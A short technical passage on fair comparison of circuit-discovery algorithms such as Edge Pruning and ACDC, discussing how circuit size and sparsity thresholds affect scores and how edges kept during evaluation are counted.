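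Most scores improve as a circuit grows, so algorithms can rank differently simply because their circuits differ in size. Bhaskar and colleagues plotted many runs at different sparsities instead of giving error bars, because Edge Pruning only approximately reaches its target sparsity. Their paper also gives a way to get exactly the desired number of edges, which is to change the threshold for rounding the masks. For algorithms such as ACDC, whose circuit sizes are known only after the search, one can run several thresholds and compare the algorithms at sizes they both reach. The comparison also has to count the edges that stay intact during evaluation, because source-level evaluation can keep many more edges than the algorithm selected.
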